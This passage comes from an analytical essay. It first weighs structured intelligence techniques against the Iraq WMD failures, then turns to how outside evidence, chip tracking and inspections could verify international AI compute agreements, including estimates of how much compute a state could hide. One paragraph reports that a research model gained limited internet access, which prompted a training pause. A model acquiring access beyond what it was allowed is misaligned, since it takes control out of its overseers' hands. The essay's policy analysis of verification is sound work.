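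The reply is only partly convincing, because the experiments gave participants the explanations. ACH may be most valuable for helping people think of more explanations, which is what observers at Semipalatinsk needed. The little evidence on this isn't encouraging. Dhami and colleagues describe tests on 27 junior engineers, in which ACH didn't consistently produce more explanations than two other techniques. That sample is too small to settle the question.

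The techniques may also work better in groups. Sheen (2021), in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, quotes a claim from a handbook Heuer co-wrote that each step prompts discussion and brings out more new ideas than an unstructured meeting. In an experiment that Dhami and colleagues review, nine groups of three students all used a shared version of ACH. Confirmation bias persisted, and was stronger in groups whose members held similar beliefs. Because every group used ACH, the experiment can't show whether it helped, but it suggests that choosing people who disagree matters at least as much as giving them a matrix.

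On this evidence, an observer should use ACH to list explanations and discard useless evidence, then use probabilities to reach an answer.

### Would the techniques have helped over Iraq?

An ACH matrix would have addressed one of the faults the inquiries found, which was counting evidence for centrifuges that fitted rockets as well. The alloy, the secrecy and the spin tests would all have been rated consistent with both. The CIA's analysts would also have had to fill in a column for rockets, which might have pushed them to get the Italian rocket's specifications. But analysts supply their own ratings. The Army's experts sincerely thought the tubes were unsuitable for rockets, and a matrix containing that mistake could easily have favoured centrifuges.

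An indicator list might have helped more. Analysts who had listed in advance the other parts a centrifuge plant needs would have had to explain why Iraq didn't seem to be buying them.

A key assumptions check was the best remedy for layering, in which analysts built one uncertain judgement on another. It would have shown that the claim about chemical weapons depended on how analysts interpreted a tanker truck, and the claim about mobile biological factories on Curveball. It wouldn't have shown that Curveball was lying, because finding that out required questioning him or investigating his background.

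Checks for deception could have helped or hurt. Asking whether Curveball had a reason to invent his story would have been useful. But analysts already suspected Iraq of constantly deceiving them, and a check aimed only at Iraq would have encouraged that suspicion.

Devil's advocacy would have added little on the tubes, because the Energy Department was already sincerely arguing that they were for rockets. Its objections needed to reach senior officials much sooner. None of the techniques would have made the CIA defer to the Energy Department on centrifuges or got the department's paper to the Army's analysts. The intelligence scholar James Wirtz told Defense Media Network that organisations, like individuals, settle on a dominant line of analysis and exclude the alternatives. An official unwilling to contradict that line just before a war can fill in a matrix to support it.

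## How far can AI oversight rely on such judgements?

An overseer told by an analyst that there is a 43% chance a site trains models has to decide whether to write to the operator, send inspectors, impose a penalty or do nothing. The groups that have drafted AI agreements, or worked out how to check them, mostly expect outside evidence to help with one part of this decision, choosing where to look.

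### What the proposals ask of outside evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each of which could check compliance by itself if states built it fully. The first three are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They include satellite images and public information only as "less robust" supplements. States would need little preparation to start on the last three layers, which rely on people, but a determined cheat could probably get around the first three until engineers have done much more work on them.

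Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres. Few companies make the chips, so chips are easier to monitor, whereas someone breaking the rules could spread one training run over many buildings. They also suggest a way to avoid having to judge what a site is doing. Inspectors could let 128 chips exchange data quickly but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for the group to join a large training run.

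The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, goes furthest. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Intelligence agencies and police would look for undeclared chips using supply records, public sources, power monitoring, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one party demands when it suspects another.

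*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals, six of which include satellite surveillance. All six also put inspectors on site. The comparison recommends using satellites as a first filter and then corroborating their findings with other evidence. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), one of the eight, expects states to be able to verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. But its scheme requires them to install special hardware in the data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides trust, so it also depends on access.

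Rules on research are even harder to check from outside, because a new training method may need only a few people and a modest number of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such rules, including a group aimed at covert projects.

### When smaller sites start to matter

How useful satellites are depends on how much compute an agreement regulates. Four of the eight proposals ban training above a set number of operations: 10²⁴ in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in two. For each size of site, the table lists what *How to Catch a GPU* reports, along with the time the site's chips would take to reach these limits at a third of full speed.

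| H100-equivalents | What an observer could see | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large cooling plant | 4 hours | 2 days | 6 months |
| 10,000 | A cooling plant too large for the building | 2 days | 17 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on hospitals and hotels | 17 days | 6 months | 48 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 6 months | 5 years | 475 years |

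Secretly breaking a training limit of 10²⁷ operations within a year would take a site that satellites should be able to find, but a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could break a limit of 10²⁴ in under three weeks. A lower limit also means that more innocent sites look suspicious. By one estimate, the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, not counting other buildings with similar cooling, such as hotels.

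The boundary at 10,000 comes from a single classifier, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the boundary assumes that nobody is hiding the site. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that observers can't rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger ones would be difficult.

Dangerous capabilities will probably need less compute over time, as algorithms improve and developers learn to train over slower connections. Overseers would then have to lower the compute limit to keep the same protection, and outside evidence would become less useful just as more people became able to break the rule. Chip tracking has less trouble with small numbers of chips, because it checks whether each chip is where its owner says it is.

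### Deciding when to act

An overseer who acts against an innocent operator pays the cost of a false alarm. One who does nothing about a guilty operator pays the cost of a miss. Acting is cheaper on average when the probability of guilt times the cost of a miss is greater than the probability of innocence times the cost of a false alarm. Put in terms of odds, the rule is:

act when the odds of a violation > cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss

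The cost of a miss is only the harm that the particular step would have prevented. A letter to a determined cheat prevents less harm than an inspection, so failing to send it does less harm. The costs in this table are invented.

| Step | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Odds needed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 1 | 20 | 1:20 | 5% |
| Inspection | 20 | 80 | 1:4 | 20% |
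| Sanction | 300 | 100 | 3:1 | 75% |

A request takes some of the operator's time, an inspection interrupts its work and may expose trade secrets, and a mistaken sanction could wreck the agreement.

If a rule banned training at the site with a 43% chance of being used for it, those odds (3:4) would justify a request and an inspection but not a sanction. Each of the 44 buildings that the signature flagged in the search of 2,000 had odds of only about 1:11, which would justify only a request. Writing to all 44 would cause about 40 units of harm through false alarms and prevent about 72. Inspecting all 44 would cause about 800 and prevent about 290.

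An inspection can also change the odds enough to decide what to do next. Suppose inspectors find clear signs of forbidden training at 90% of guilty sites and wrongly think they have found them at 5% of innocent ones, a likelihood ratio of 18. Finding such signs at the site with a 43% probability of guilt would raise the odds of guilt to 13.5:1, well past the level for a sanction. Finding none would lower the probability to about 7%.

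The rule can be dangerous because it compares each step only with doing nothing. A government that expected a catastrophe might rate the harm from a miss at 10,000, and a 3% chance of guilt would then justify a sanction. The government would punish the owners of all 44 flagged buildings, about 40 of them innocent. President Clinton's advisers reasoned in a similar way about nerve gas before the strike on Al-Shifa. When an inspection is possible and quick, the overseer should compare a sanction now with an inspection first. The great harm from a miss is then a reason to send inspectors sooner.

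### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. The company described the pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. The episode is a useful test of how well an outsider could check a promised pause.

Photographs would have been almost no help, because OpenAI could have given the idle chips to customers or to other research, and the fans would have kept spinning. Purchases and job advertisements wouldn't have changed over eleven days, and a model could have come out slightly late for many reasons.

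An observer with a meter might have done better by seeing the rhythm of a large training run stop on 20 September and return on 1 October. But the rhythm also stops when a run finishes, crashes or moves elsewhere, so the observer would have needed meters at every site OpenAI used, most of which belong to other companies. If OpenAI kept training smaller models, those runs could have hidden the change.

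Only insiders could have confirmed which models had stopped. The engineers would have known, and the company's records of which jobs ran on which chips would have shown it. OpenAI's statement is fairly good evidence, because if it were false, many employees would know and any of them could say so. A similar statement from a government with a small, hand-picked staff would be much weaker evidence.

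If a regulator thought there was a 10% chance that some of the halted work had continued, that would justify asking for the records but not sending inspectors. Eleven days is still long enough to matter, because a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at a third of full speed could perform about 6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, six times the AI Act's threshold.

### Nuclear and chemical inspections

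The IAEA has combined leads gathered from outside with inspections for decades. Under its ordinary agreements, inspectors concentrated on the material that governments declared, and before 1991 they missed most of Iraq's secret programme. In 1997 the agency approved the Additional Protocol, which states can choose to adopt. Those that do must report more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit other places to check for anything undeclared, normally with 24 hours' notice. The agency uses public sources, satellite images and information from governments to decide where to go.

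Inspectors have confirmed leads by visiting sites, even without the protocol. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly identified a secret nuclear site at Natanz. Inspectors went there the following February and saw an enrichment plant under construction. An observer with only the group's statement would have had to rely on a claim from opponents of the Iranian government.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, appears stronger in its written terms. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The treaty's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The accused state can still protect unrelated secrets during the inspection.

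No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention is known to have ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser whose inspectors find nothing would be embarrassed, might have to reveal its sources, and could face a demand to inspect its own sites in return. These consequences of a false alarm are so serious that, under the decision rule, suspicion alone rarely justifies a request. Visits under the nuclear Additional Protocol happen regularly, so they are much less accusatory. Six of the eight AI proposals include challenge inspections, and their drafters should probably add frequent visits that require no suspicion, some to randomly chosen sites.

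An agreement also has to specify what happens when a state refuses an inspection. Baker and colleagues note that the partners could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a violation. The second option is safer because a refusal doesn't prove that anything is hidden. North Korea refused for months to open tunnels that turned out to be empty. If refusal were itself a violation, the partners could penalise it without claiming to know what was inside.

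### How much could a cheat hide?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tried to estimate this for *AI 2040*, a scenario it published in July 2026 in which the United States and China agree to keep nearly all their chips in data centres that the other side can inspect. A supplement models a covert Chinese project. A reader quoted the supplement's main estimate in the discussion of *Plan A*, the group's follow-up post on further research.

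The model assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both sides act competently. Under these assumptions, China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than the estimate for all of Colossus 2. These figures don't account for any chance that the United States finds the project later.

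According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the group thinks a project this small would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The reasoning depends on how much compute matters to AI research. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a factor of about 6, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for a hundredfold cut, the slowdown would be a factor of 36, with a range of 12 to 64.

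If this is right, verification doesn't have to find every chip, because missing a small project would do fairly little harm. But this assumes that the hidden project doesn't make up for its lack of chips with stolen models or better algorithms. The conclusion would also fail if developers could train dangerous AI on the kind of hardware a university owns, because then, as Astral Codex Ten concedes, anyone could be hiding enough hardware to do it.

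The starting count of chips would also have to be very good. The low and high ends of Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, almost as much as the total stock the model expects China to hide. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that states could declare, but outside observers would have to find the other 1%.

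### Accusations, access and disclosure

One objection to acting on outside evidence is that accusations can provoke the accused. In 1993, after American satellite images suggested that North Korea was hiding nuclear waste, the IAEA demanded a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The danger would be greater under the *AI 2040* plan, because each country would place data centres where the other could destroy them. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a false alarm could then lead to sabotage or a pre-emptive attack. Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, compares this with nuclear deterrence, where radar can show that missiles are in the air. AI has no equally clear signal, so governments would depend on experts who often disagree. The critique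 also objects that the plan has no way to settle disputes short of destroying compute. One of the scenario's defenders replied that the plan's loose arrangement would still improve on the present, and invited critics to propose something better.

These objections are strongest against plans that go straight from suspicion to punishment, and much weaker against requests for information. But governments sometimes make accusations in public. In February 2026, Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* reported an American official's claim that DeepSeek had a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's latest Blackwell chips, which US rules barred it from buying. The United States was reportedly unsure how DeepSeek had got them.

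DeepSeek's job advertisements in Ulanqab two months later made the location more believable, but they revealed nothing about the chips, and a photograph of the roof couldn't have either. The official may have had secret evidence. Without such evidence, the claim would justify asking DeepSeek and Nvidia's resellers for records, but other governments would have little reason to support a penalty.

Inspections also have drawbacks. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that, under the plan, governments could easily read most of what people and businesses send to AI systems. Satellite images show less but are far less intrusive, which is a good reason to use them first.

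Another objection is that governments should simply require companies to explain what they are doing. In 2026 the American think tank IFP recommended that AI companies publish how far they have automated their own research, and that Congress require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. According to Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, outside experts could use this information to model where AI research is heading. The information would also replace some of the evidence lost when companies need fewer researchers and advertise fewer jobs.

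For a company that generally obeys the law, disclosure is clearly better than counting its cooling fans. It can include things that photographs can't show, such as how much of a site's compute goes to training. But it works only where a government can punish false statements, so it would do little about a secret project run by a rival state. Where it does apply, it gives outside observers specific claims to check, as Khazna's announcements did in Ajman, and observers have been much better at checking claims than at searching from scratch.
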